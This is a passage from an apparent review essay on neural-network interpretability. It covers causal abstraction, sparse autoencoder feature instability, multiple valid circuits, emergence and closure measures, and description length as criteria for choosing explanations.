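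CAE also depends on an intervention distribution, but less than EI does. If the high-level model is exactly right, the error is zero under any distribution, so the choice matters only when the model is sometimes wrong. For the strict layer in the earlier example of three features stored in two neurons, the explanation "each detector responds to its own feature" is wrong 50% of the time when all interventions are equally likely, and 0.03% of the time when they are as frequent as in the data. The explanation is inexact in both cases, but whether it seems good enough depends on the distribution.

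### Flexible maps can fit any algorithm

The most serious objection to causal abstraction concerns the map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is a valid abstraction of every network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
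2. Every layer has different activations for different inputs.
3. In every layer, some activation vector can produce each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

The result covers interventions that copy values from other runs, the kind IIA uses. The assumptions are strong but not absurd. For example, the paper shows that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second assumption if their activations have unlimited precision.

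The addition network shows how a flexible map can succeed. One unusual way to add three digits *x*, *y* and *z* is to split *x* into its parity *p* (0 if even, 1 if odd) and its half *k*, rounded down, then output 2*k* + *p* + *y* + *z*. Replacing *p* in a run on (1, 2, 3) with its value from (4, 5, 6) changes *x* from 1 to 0, so this algorithm predicts an output of 5.

If a layer has different activations for each of the 1,000 inputs, a flexible map can decode the input (1, 2, 3) from the activations, change the 1 to 0, and write back the activations that the network normally has on (0, 2, 3). The network then outputs 5. The same procedure works for every pair of inputs, so IIA is 100%, whatever method the network uses to add. The map alone separates the parity from the rest of *x*.

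For other algorithms, a swap can create a combination of values that no input produces. The map in the proof then pairs this combination with an unused activation vector that makes the network give the required output.

### Tests on trained and random networks

The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also checked whether training can find one. They compared three kinds of map: one that leaves the neurons as they are, a linear map that rotates or reflects the axes, and a reversible neural network.

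In one task, a small network receives two pairs of vectors and returns true if the vectors match in both pairs or in neither, and false otherwise. With linear maps, IIA for the natural algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, which suggests the algorithm's variables are no longer easy to find there. With non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so the type of map can affect where a variable appears to be. The most complex maps also reached more than 80% IIA on a network with random weights.

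The other task was indirect object identification, using Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The high-level algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Only the two largest models learned the task, but non-linear maps reached 100% IIA on models of every size with random weights. The theorem does not cover this result, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

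Some attempts failed. In the task with four vectors, IIA for an algorithm that copies the first vector stayed at about 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map that was too small, since the network seemed to retain the vector. On the name task, IIA was low when the test used names that did not appear in training. The second failure matters more because it suggests that the map learned facts about particular names instead of a variable that the network uses in general.

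### Restricting the maps

Allowing only linear maps seems to make the test more informative. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) with a linear map rose as the model learned the task, while IIA with a large non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout. But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot turn that intuition into a formal argument. The linear map's IIA was also sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may partly learn the task itself.

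Researchers also disagree about what counts as linear. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, though it cites examples in smaller networks. It cites research on the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle, as evidence of linear features with several dimensions. Sutter and colleagues count the same research as evidence against linearity. The linear reading is reasonable for interchange interventions, because a linear map can isolate the plane that contains the circle and swap the whole plane.

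Restricting the map to linear functions rules out the parity trick in some networks but not in others. Suppose a network stores *x*, *y* and *z* as the activations of three neurons and adds them up. No linear map can isolate the parity of *x*, because raising *x* by 1 must change the parity and raising it by 2 must not. Suppose another network stores *x* on ten neurons, one per digit, with only the neuron for the current digit active, and the next layer adds up the digits. Consider the direction with weight +1 on the neurons for even digits and −1 on those for odd digits. Swapping in another input's component along this direction changes the output by exactly 1 if the two values of *x* differ in parity and leaves it unchanged otherwise, so IIA is 100%. The parity description is valid for this network, although hardly anyone would choose it to explain addition.

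Researchers can also make the test stricter without requiring the map to be linear. Sutter and colleagues required the map to work on new names, which rejects maps that have memorised their training examples. Méloux and colleagues list three other safeguards: giving each high-level variable its own low-level variables, testing the omitted ones, and intervening on several variables at once. They write that these reduce the problem but do not eliminate it.

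Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, also argue that aligning a network with an algorithm is necessary for an interpretation but does not guarantee that the network implements the algorithm. They instead test whether two networks share an algorithm, without identifying it. Their method makes variants of each network by changing parts that do not matter for the task, then checks how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's. Among 600 small transformers that used six known algorithms to detect permutations, it recognised those that shared an algorithm. But the method also depends on linear maps, so the question of which maps to allow remains.

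### Several levels can pass

Even with a well-chosen class of maps, causal abstraction does not select one level. The complete network always passes, under a map that changes nothing. At the other extreme, a model with only an input and an output passes for any network that gives the right answers. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues treat purely behavioural tests as this special case of causal abstraction. In an addition network that calculates *x* + *y* first, the two-step model also passes.

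Choosing the level with the smallest error would not help, because the neurons always have an error of zero. This rule would always favour the finest description, when a researcher looking for a readable explanation wants a coarser one. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In their view, no metric of consistency can determine which valid abstractions are also good explanations, including whether they are simple and at an appropriate level.

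CAE can still bound the error across a stack of levels. If the interventions at each level match up and the distance measure is total variation (the largest difference between the probabilities two models assign to the same event), the total error is at most the sum of the errors between adjacent levels. For example, if a feature-level model has an error of 0.02 relative to the neurons, and a circuit model has an error of 0.03 relative to the features, the circuit model's error relative to the neurons is at most 0.05.

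Several levels pass the test for the benchmark's processor, the MOS 6502. Méloux and colleagues simulate it at the level of transistors, logic gates and instructions, and count each higher level as a valid abstraction of those below. They compare only the values in the processor's registers, so they do not test how individual transistors map to individual gates. Still, all three descriptions predict the same register values, and a programmer and a chip designer would have good reasons to choose different ones.

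## Several feature sets and circuits can fit the same network

Two descriptions of a network at the same level of abstraction can compete, unlike descriptions of a processor as transistors, gates and instructions, where each summarises the one below it. For example, one sparse autoencoder (SAE) may describe a layer with separate features for "blue" and "square" where another has a single feature for "blue square", and two circuits may locate the same behaviour in different neurons. If both descriptions pass the same tests, a researcher who has found only one of them has little reason to call it the only correct one.

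### Larger dictionaries add features and split others

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into others). They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. They compared the SAEs by copying features from a larger one into a smaller one, a technique they call stitching. If adding a feature lowers the reconstruction error, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it raises the error, the smaller SAE already had that information and the reconstruction now includes it twice, so the feature should replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

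Trying every combination would take too long, so the team sorted features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as new if its similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the larger SAE's 1,536 features were new compared with the smaller SAE's 768. One of them responds to "make sure", and its nearest counterparts have a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all the new features to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%, which closed about half of the error gap between the two SAEs.

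Most of the remaining features represent the same information as the smaller dictionary's features but divide it more finely, which researchers call feature splitting. Leask and colleagues cite an earlier example in which a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three features for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Researchers partly choose where to draw the line between new and split features. For Gemma 2 2B, the team lowered the similarity threshold to 0.4 after looking at the data.

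Some features in the larger SAEs resembled several features in a smaller one, which suggests that they were combinations of those features. SAE training encourages such combinations because it penalises feature activation. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE can represent every coloured shape using six features with two active at a time, or nine features, one per combination, with only one active at a time. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, the standard penalty for a blue square is 1 + 1 = 2 with separate features but √2 ≈ 1.41 with one feature along the diagonal, and both reconstruct it perfectly.

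To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the dictionary directions of an existing one. The meta-SAE represented 49,152 features using 2,304 elements, with about four elements per feature. The feature for Albert Einstein combined several elements, including ones for scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's elements, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

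This is good evidence that many features share parts, but weaker evidence that the parts are more fundamental than the features. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the dictionary directions, so its decompositions are incomplete. A model might also use "Einstein" as a single unit even if that direction overlaps with "scientist". Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose the dictionary size that suits their task, and they are uncertain whether canonical units exist at all.

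### Retraining the same SAE

Features can change even if the dictionary size doesn't. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain an SAE with a different random seed, often fewer than half of the features stay the same. Leask and colleagues found more overlap, with counterparts for 94% of features when they compared SAEs of equal size. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) applied the same 0.7 threshold to 96 SAEs that differed only in their seed, and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average.

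That average combines many features that came back in nearly every run with a smaller group that came back in almost none. Removing unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even though the team removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their lower activity. The unstable features also tracked spelling more often, with 39% of their automatic descriptions mentioning substrings, compared with 11% for stable features.

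The individual unstable directions changed from run to run, but together they covered a similar region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different SAEs often learn different axes for the same region. The region is large, with an effective dimension about 60% of the layer's, so some overlap would occur by chance. Still, a claim about a group of features may hold after retraining even if a claim about one of its members does not.

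### Nested dictionaries and atomic features

One response is to train large dictionaries to keep their general features. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) addresses absorption, a problem related to splitting in which a specialised feature takes over part of a general one. In a small model trained on children's stories, a feature for female words stopped responding to "Lily" once a larger SAE had a separate "Lily" feature. Someone who looked only at the general feature would conclude that the model does not treat Lily as a female name.

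A Matryoshka SAE contains nested dictionaries. In the main experiment, the first 2,048 features had to reconstruct the activations on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. Early features therefore cannot leave gaps for later ones to fill. On a test with features for the first letter of a word, absorption fell from 0.49 in an ordinary SAE to 0.05, and the number of features needed per letter fell from three to one. The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance (70% instead of 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

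Matryoshka sparse autoencoders are an improvement for anyone who wants general and specific features in one dictionary, but they do not make the dictionary unique. Researchers choose the nested sizes, and *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the method does not guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue for the stronger view that a unique set of features exists. They assume that every activation vector is an exact sum of at most *K* features from a dictionary of *M*. They prove that, under certain conditions, no other dictionary can represent every vector exactly with fewer than *K* features each, and any dictionary with fewer than *M* features needs at least 2*K* of them for some vectors.

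One condition of the theorem is that the features vary richly in strength. In the coloured shapes example, if colour and shape are simply on or off, the nine-feature dictionary is exact and uses one feature at a time instead of two, so uniqueness fails. If some shapes are strongly blue but faintly square, and others the reverse, no single "blue square" direction fits them all. The theorem cannot show that a real network has atomic features, because the network might not meet its conditions.

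Peng and colleagues also predict that larger SAEs should keep the most common features of smaller ones, and that general features lost through splitting should return once the dictionary is large enough. In tests on two text-embedding models, about 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072. Some general features disappeared and then returned. Pairs of SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their features. These results suggest that SAE features are not arbitrary, but they support a shared core of common features more than a complete and unique list.

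### Comparing SAEs with random baselines

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can explain much of the variance in activations without recovering the features that produced them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested four types of SAE on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Each SAE had the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When all features were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features, and one found only 3 of the 3,200.

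When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, TopK's recovery fell to 43% and the other three recovered 7–9%. All four mainly found the most common features, which fits Peng and colleagues' prediction about which features an SAE learns first. So even if a true set of features exists, good reconstruction is poor evidence that an SAE has found it.

Real models have no known answer to check against, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions whose parts they had fixed at random values. The table gives results for one type of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Probing accuracy measures how well the best single feature identifies a concept such as a profession, and guessing would score 0.50. The editing score measures whether swapping features can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language.

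| Version | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept close to random starting points | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder weights fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues describe the baselines as matching trained SAEs, which is fair for probing accuracy and automated interpretability but too strong for editing. In probing, completely random directions come within 0.03 of the trained SAE's accuracy. In automated interpretability, the baseline kept close to its starting points scored 0.88 and the trained SAE scored 0.90. The editing score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving the others alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. Random directions score barely above that, while the trained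 SAE scores well above it.

The version that nearly matches the trained SAE on editing is only partly random, because its directions could change during training as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. That limit still allows a direction to have a similarity of 0.6 with something it learned, whereas two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Across all settings, the trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

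The baselines are most useful as a minimum standard. A clear automatic description hardly distinguishes a feature from one that stayed near a random direction. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of SAEs themselves.

### Every circuit in a tiny network

Circuits have the same problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that passed standard tests in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is on if exactly one of two inputs is on.

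They searched in two ways. In the first, they ran every possible subnetwork on its own and kept the 85 that always gave the right answer. They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, requiring every label to be consistent with the labels of the neurons feeding into it. For example, a neuron that adds up the two inputs has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. It works as an OR gate if 1 and 2 both count as "on", and as an AND gate if only 2 does. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent labellings each, or 45,543 in total.

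In the other search, they started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' internal variables with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. They found 159 such mappings, including some for each algorithm, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

| Search | Median number of explanations, two neurons per hidden layer | Median, five neurons per hidden layer |
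|---|---|---|
| Circuit first, then labels | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm first, then location | 8 | 3,700 |

Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though only up to four gates. This gives some hope that language models will have fewer explanations too, since they fit many tasks into the same neurons. But in the same study, a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

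These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Two circuits that differ by one connection count separately. XOR also has only four inputs apart from added noise, which leaves few cases for telling explanations apart. Redundancy adds circuits too. Suppose a network adds the outputs of two pathways, each of which gives 1 if the inputs differ and 0 otherwise, and any total above 0.5 counts as "on". Either pathway alone gives the right answer on every input, so each qualifies as a circuit, and so does the pair.

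A test that also overwrites the omitted components, as the full Causal Abstraction Error does, would reject the single pathways. Méloux and colleagues similarly recommend requiring a causal justification for every component an explanation leaves out. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation is enough, because it could mean rejecting a completely different explanation for having one extra node.

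### When several explanations do no harm

Méloux and colleagues also consider the view that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. An explanation of a network could likewise be good enough if it lets people predict and control the network.

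This is convincing as long as the alternative explanations predict the same result for whatever the researcher plans to do. In the network with two pathways, a circuit containing only one of them correctly predicts every answer, but deleting that pathway doesn't remove the behaviour because the other still produces it. Having several valid explanations is therefore harmless for predicting the network's ordinary behaviour but can mislead someone trying to edit it. Someone who relies on a circuit to argue that a model has lost a dangerous ability needs to know whether another pathway can still produce it.

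### Comparing interpretations without choosing one

Sun and Toneva's test for a shared algorithm doesn't require picking one description. Under the definition it uses, two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

The Congruity test compares altered versions of two networks with both originals. If the networks share an interpretation, an altered version's activations should be closer to those of its own original only about half the time, which gives a score close to 1. If altered versions are always closer to their own original, the score is 0.

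On indirect object identification, the task with Mary and John, average scores were 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier work that found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. The families also differ in architecture and training data, which could lower the score between them even if the algorithm were the same. These differences are less likely to be the whole explanation because, in the permutation experiment, networks with different architectures scored highly if they shared an algorithm.

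If the method holds up, researchers could interpret a small model and apply the result to a larger one. They would still have to choose a level of abstraction, though. To make the variants, they need to know which components lie outside the circuit, and the XOR network had 85 candidate circuits. Sun and Toneva also define an interpretation relative to a chosen level of abstraction, because they found that a definition without one has pathological consequences.

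### Three grades of claim

It is therefore important to say exactly what an experiment supports. Joshi and colleagues sort claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, whose rungs are, from lowest to highest, associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about individual cases. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next. They put SAE training and automatic feature descriptions on the lowest rung, because both rely only on observed activations, and ablating a circuit one rung higher.

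Their counterfactual rung covers questions such as what change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt. In a deterministic network, a researcher can test a proposed answer by rerunning the prompt with that change. Showing that a feature is the unit the network uses is harder, because the researcher must also rule out rival features.

| Claim about a feature and refusal | Evidence needed | What remains open |
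|---|---|---|
| It correlates with refusal | Its activation predicts refusal on new prompts | Whether the model uses it |
| Changing it changes refusal | Interventions on the feature have a larger effect than the same interventions on comparable features | Whether the model normally works this way, and whether other features would do as well |
| It is the unit the network uses for refusal | Experiments in which this feature and its rivals predict different results | Rivals that nobody has tested |

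Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance, meaning that changing it has an effect, from its causal role, meaning the operation it performs. A successful intervention can establish relevance while leaving the role uncertain. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one brain region immediately stops the birds from singing, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover their song. The sudden silencing also disrupts other circuits, so its effect is a poor guide to what the region does. Ablations in language models can be similarly misleading, because later components may compensate for the one removed.

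Hu and colleagues recommend establishing a role by stating the proposed operation in advance and predicting which later quantities should change and which should not. They also recommend checking what is stable across training runs. If the individual features change but the region they cover stays the same, the claim should be about the region.

### Rewriting "this feature represents X"

Suppose a researcher writes, "This feature represents refusal." The sentence could make any of the three claims in the table. A more informative version, with invented numbers, would be:

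> Feature 4,021 of a 16,384-feature TopK SAE, trained on the residual stream after layer 12, is active on 90% of the harmful requests that the model refuses and 4% of those it answers. We tested the feature on 500 new pairs of English requests, one refused and one answered. Copying its value from one request to the other, with the other features and the SAE's reconstruction error held fixed, switched the model between refusing and answering 60% of the time. Copying other features of similar strength did so 3% of the time, and copying everything in the layer except this feature's direction did so 8% of the time. SAEs trained with nine other seeds all contained a closely matching feature. We did not test other languages, prompts designed to get around refusals, or small groups of neurons.

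The opening words specify the map from activations to the feature. They include the type of SAE because deleting features for the same word can have different effects under different SAEs, as Cho and colleagues found. A researcher who used a flexible non-linear map would also have to show that the map does not work equally well on a random network. The description of the copying specifies the intervention, and the researcher should add whether it produced activations outside the model's normal range. The 500 pairs are the inputs for which the claim has support.

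The comparisons rule out the possibilities that any strong feature would have the same effect, that the rest of the layer carries most of the information, and that the feature is an accident of one training run. A researcher who had only the first sentence of the new version could write that the feature "is active when the model refuses". With the copying experiment as well, the researcher could write that it "can change whether the model refuses".

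Even the full version does not establish that the feature is the network's own unit, because it does not test an alternative. If thirty neurons reversed the response just as often, on the same requests and with equally few side effects, these experiments would give no reason to prefer the feature over the neurons.

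## Prediction, closure, compression and purpose as grounds for choosing

If a feature and a group of thirty neurons pass the same tests, a researcher needs a further reason to prefer one. The feature might predict something that no single neuron predicts, or belong to a level whose future states can be worked out without information from lower levels. It might also allow a shorter description of the network, or suit the researcher's purpose. Each reason has led to a criterion, and applying each criterion requires its own choices.

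### Predicting more than the parts do

Partial information decomposition divides the mutual information between several sources and a target into unique information, which only one source provides; redundant information, which different sources each provide alone; and synergistic information, which requires sources together. *Greater than the parts* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) uses a pair of eyes as an example. Information about colour is redundant because either eye provides it alone, while stereoscopic information about depth is synergistic because it requires both.

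*Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) uses this method to define emergence. A variable *V*, calculated from the system's current state, is causally emergent if it gives information about the system's future that no part gives on its own. Stricter versions compare *V* with groups of two or more parts.

In one of their examples, a row of on/off elements changes state at random, except that its parity (whether the number of "on" elements is even or odd) tends to persist. If parity persists 90% of the time, the current parity gives 0.53 bits of information about the next one, while no single element predicts anything.

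All the elements together determine the parity, so together they also give 0.53 bits. This kind of emergence is therefore compatible with the data-processing inequality. It shows only that someone who studies the elements one at a time will miss information, not that a macroscale carries more information than its microscale.

Calculating the full decomposition is hard in large systems, so researchers usually calculate a simpler quantity:

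Ψ = *I*(*V*; *V*′) − Σⱼ *I*(*Xⱼ*; *V*′)

where *Xⱼ* is one part of the system and *V*′ is the value of *V* at the next step. If Ψ is positive, *V* is emergent. If it is zero or negative, the test is inconclusive, because the sum can count the same information many times. Suppose ten neurons always share one value, which is on or off equally often and never changes. If *V* is that value, it predicts itself with 1 bit of information, but so does each neuron, and Ψ is 1 − 10 = −9.

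In *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (2026), Sas, Rosas and colleagues correct for this by adding back the shared information. In the example, their first correction adds 9 bits and raises Ψ to 0, which is the correct value because any one neuron predicts as well as *V* does. They tested the correction on groups of ten animals, using the group's centre of mass as *V*. In a simulated flock whose members did not avoid each other, it raised the average Ψ from −1.39 to 0.66. In real schools of fish, it raised Ψ from −0.01 to 0.98.

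Sas and colleagues treat these positive results as correct partly because the animals visibly move as a group, so the tests don't show how well the measure would work where nobody knows what to look for. The ranking of the flocks also depends on how much of the correction is applied. A moderately loose flock scores higher than the tight one with no correction or only the first, but lower with the complete correction.

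Ψ can be positive even when no mechanism combines the parts. In the earlier example, two neurons, *a* and *b*, swap values at every step. If they differ at one step, they differ at the next, and if they match, they still match. The variable "whether *a* and *b* differ" therefore gives 1 bit of information about its own next value. Neither neuron predicts it alone, so Ψ is 1 and the variable counts as emergent, although each neuron only copies the other. *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025) reports a similar result for random walkers, where Ψ detected collective behaviour that did not come from higher-order interactions.

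The same example shows how much Ψ depends on the choice of parts. If an analyst describes the pair by the value of *a* and by whether *a* and *b* differ, the supposedly emergent variable becomes one of the parts, and Ψ falls to 0. Mediano and colleagues regard this dependence as a feature of a theory about parts and wholes. That is reasonable if the parts are birds, but we were supposed to use the criterion to decide whether a neural network's parts are neurons or directions.

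The analyst must usually supply *V* as well. Rosas and colleagues prove that a system has some emergent variable exactly when its parts have synergistic information about its future, but this result does not identify the variable. When Ψ is computed from observed activity, it supports only claims about prediction. Mediano and colleagues note that the same formulas can support causal claims if the probabilities come from interventions, but then the analyst must again choose an intervention distribution.

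*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) uses an extended version of the method to sort the information two components carry from one step to the next into 16 kinds. One kind is information that is synergistic at first and later belongs to a single component. This sorting can help a researcher find components that need studying together, but it can't establish that those components were the right ones to start with.

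### Levels that predict themselves

Closure avoids the problem of choosing parts by comparing a coarse variable with the whole fine-grained state. Barnett and Seth (2021), in *Dynamical independence*, call a coarse variable *Y* dynamically independent of a system *X* if

*I*(next *Y*; past *X* | past *Y*) = 0

This means that knowing the history of *X* as well as the history of *Y* does not improve predictions of *Y*'s future. In a galaxy, for instance, the average position and total momentum of the stars predict their own future without data on individual stars. Barnett and Seth add that an arbitrary coarse-graining will almost certainly fail this test. The sum of the activations of all odd-numbered neurons would normally fail too, because the next sum depends on which of those neurons are active.

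The quantity on the left measures how badly a variable fails. In the chain where *a* leads to *b*, *b* leads to *c*, and *c* leads back to itself, suppose an analyst merges *a* and *b* and starts the chain in each state equally often. Two thirds of the runs start in the merged state, where knowing the exact state adds 1 bit of information about what comes next, so the shortfall is 0.67 bits.

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, compare closed levels to software. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the result depends on the values of a and b but not on the details of the transistors that store them. To test a coarse process *Z* for this kind of independence, they group histories in two ways:

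1. Put histories of *Z* in the same group if they lead to the same predictions about the future of *Z*.
2. Do the same with histories of the fine-grained system, again grouping them by what they predict about *Z*.

If the two sets of groups match, *Z* contains every distinction that matters to its own future. Rosas and colleagues call this causal closure and prove that it holds exactly when the fine-grained system predicts *Z*'s future no better than *Z* does. Like Ψ, causal closure supports claims about interventions only if the analyst has observed every relevant variable.

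One of their examples is a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which every neuron connects to every other. The network stores several patterns of activity in its weights. Its overlap with a stored pattern is 1 if the current activity matches the pattern, −1 if it is the exact opposite, and close to 0 if the two are unrelated. The total input to neuron *j* is

*hⱼ* = Σ *pⱼ* × (current overlap with pattern *p*)

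where the sum covers all the stored patterns and *pⱼ* is the value of neuron *j* in pattern *p*. The overlaps therefore determine the probabilities of the next state. A network of 1,000 neurons that stores five patterns has a closed description with only five numbers.

This is the clearest case so far of a higher level that follows from how a neural network works. Each overlap is a direction in activation space, so the closed level consists of features. However, it is closed only when all the overlaps are taken together. Suppose a network without noise stores two patterns that agree on exactly half of the neurons, and its current state has an overlap of 0.4 with pattern 1. If the state's overlap with pattern 2 is 0.2, the network moves to pattern 1 at the next step, but if it is 0.6, the network moves to pattern 2. The overlap with pattern 1 is therefore not enough to predict its own next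 value. Similarly, evidence that a dictionary of features is self-contained would not show that any single feature is.

### What closure leaves undecided

More than one level of a system can be closed, so closure alone doesn't determine which level to choose. The complete microscale is always closed, and so is a variable that never changes. Rosas and colleagues describe a random walk on a network of communities with three nested closed levels: the exact node, the community it belongs to, and the size of that community. They prove that the closed levels of any system form a lattice, which organizes the possible levels but doesn't identify a best one.

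Pure noise can also pass, because if nothing predicts a variable, the microscale predicts it no better than its own history does. Barnett and Seth acknowledge that an independent process may predict itself badly or not at all. Rosas and colleagues deal with this by comparing the groups of histories that matter for prediction. Noise has only one such group, as does a variable that never changes, so they classify both as trivial. They also count two exact copies of a process as the same computation. This would help interpretability researchers, who could otherwise mistake two features that always carry the same information for two discoveries.

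Hoel objects that closure doesn't measure what a level adds to a causal account. This applies to the version of the two-block system in which every state leads only back to itself, because the blocks form a perfectly closed level but bring no gain in CP. Seth, who helped develop both closure theories, told Quanta Magazine that a useful coarse-grained description is not enough to define an emergent phenomenon. Hoel's objection is correct about ranking levels, but it doesn't weaken closure as a test of whether a level is valid.

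In practice, a closure test on long-run data can pass an invalid level, such as the three-state chain with *a* and *b* merged. Dynamical consistency, which Rosas and colleagues call strong lumpability, avoids this problem because it depends on the transition probabilities, not on how often the states occur.

A researcher could apply closure to a language model by testing whether the features in one layer predict those in the next as well as the full activations do. The activations normally determine the next layer completely, so the features fall short by however much uncertainty about the next layer's features remains once the current ones are known. An SAE would fail an exact test if its reconstruction error affected the next layer's features. The theories would also need some adaptation, because they use the same map at every step, while each layer's SAE usually has its own dictionary.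 Rosas and colleagues say that large systems are difficult to analyse because there can be very many relevant groups of histories.

### The shortest accurate description

Compression offers a way to rank the levels that survive. According to Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, a claim of emergence requires at least a coarse-graining and a compressed description that still makes good predictions. The principle of minimum description length makes this precise by converting everything into bits. For an SAE, the total is

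bits for the dictionary + bits for the features active on each input + bits for the remaining errors

A larger dictionary may reduce the errors, but it takes more bits to write down, and each active feature takes more bits to identify. Going from 768 features to 98,304, the range that Leask and colleagues tested, adds 7 bits per active feature, because the dictionary is 128 times as large. The extra features are worth having only if they save more bits than they add. A training objective that only rewards accuracy and penalises activity does not count these extra bits.

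In the example of three colours and three shapes, this can lead to choosing six separate features, where standard SAE training would favour nine combined ones. Suppose all nine combinations are equally common, the layer has 512 neurons, and each number takes 16 bits. Each direction then takes 8,192 bits to write down. The number of bits needed to describe an object depends on the code. A crude code allows any two of the six features, which gives 15 pairs, while a better code uses the fact that every object has one colour and one shape.

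| Dictionary | Bits for all directions | Bits per object, crude code | Bits per object, better code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six separate features | 49,152 | 3.91 | 3.17 |
| Nine combined features | 73,728 | 3.17 | 3.17 |

The six separate features always give the shorter total with the better code, but with the crude code the nine combined features give the shorter total after about 33,000 objects. Two researchers studying the same network therefore need to agree on a code and an amount of data before they can expect the same answer.

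Description length handles rare errors more convincingly than a fixed limit on accuracy does. For the strict layer that stores three features in two neurons, the explanation "each detector responds to its own feature" is wrong on about 3 inputs in 10,000. Marking those exceptions takes roughly 0.004 bits per input. An analyst could instead add the rule "unless two or more features are present, in which case no detector responds". If that rule takes 50 bits to state, adding it shortens the total description once there are more than about 13,000 inputs. Effective information led to different levels for the strict and lenient layers, whereas an analyst using description length starts with the same simple account of both and adds the exception when there is enough data to justify it.

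The method also applies to weights. A layer that connects 512 neurons to 512 others has 262,144 weights. Suppose its weight matrix is the sum of 100 simple parts, each defined by two lists of 512 numbers. All the parts together take 102,400 numbers to write down, and if only three parts matter on a particular input, explaining that input takes 3,072. These parts come closer to describing the mechanism than a dictionary of activations does, because the weights determine what the network would do on inputs outside the sample.

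Shortness alone is a poor guide to whether a description is valid. A description of activations can be short and accurate without showing which activations affect the output. If the goal is only to reproduce the network's answers, the shortest description may be a rule such as "use the verb that agrees with the subject", which leaves out the network's internal workings. Researchers therefore need to require that descriptions also be accurate under interventions, as causal abstraction does, before they look for the shortest one.

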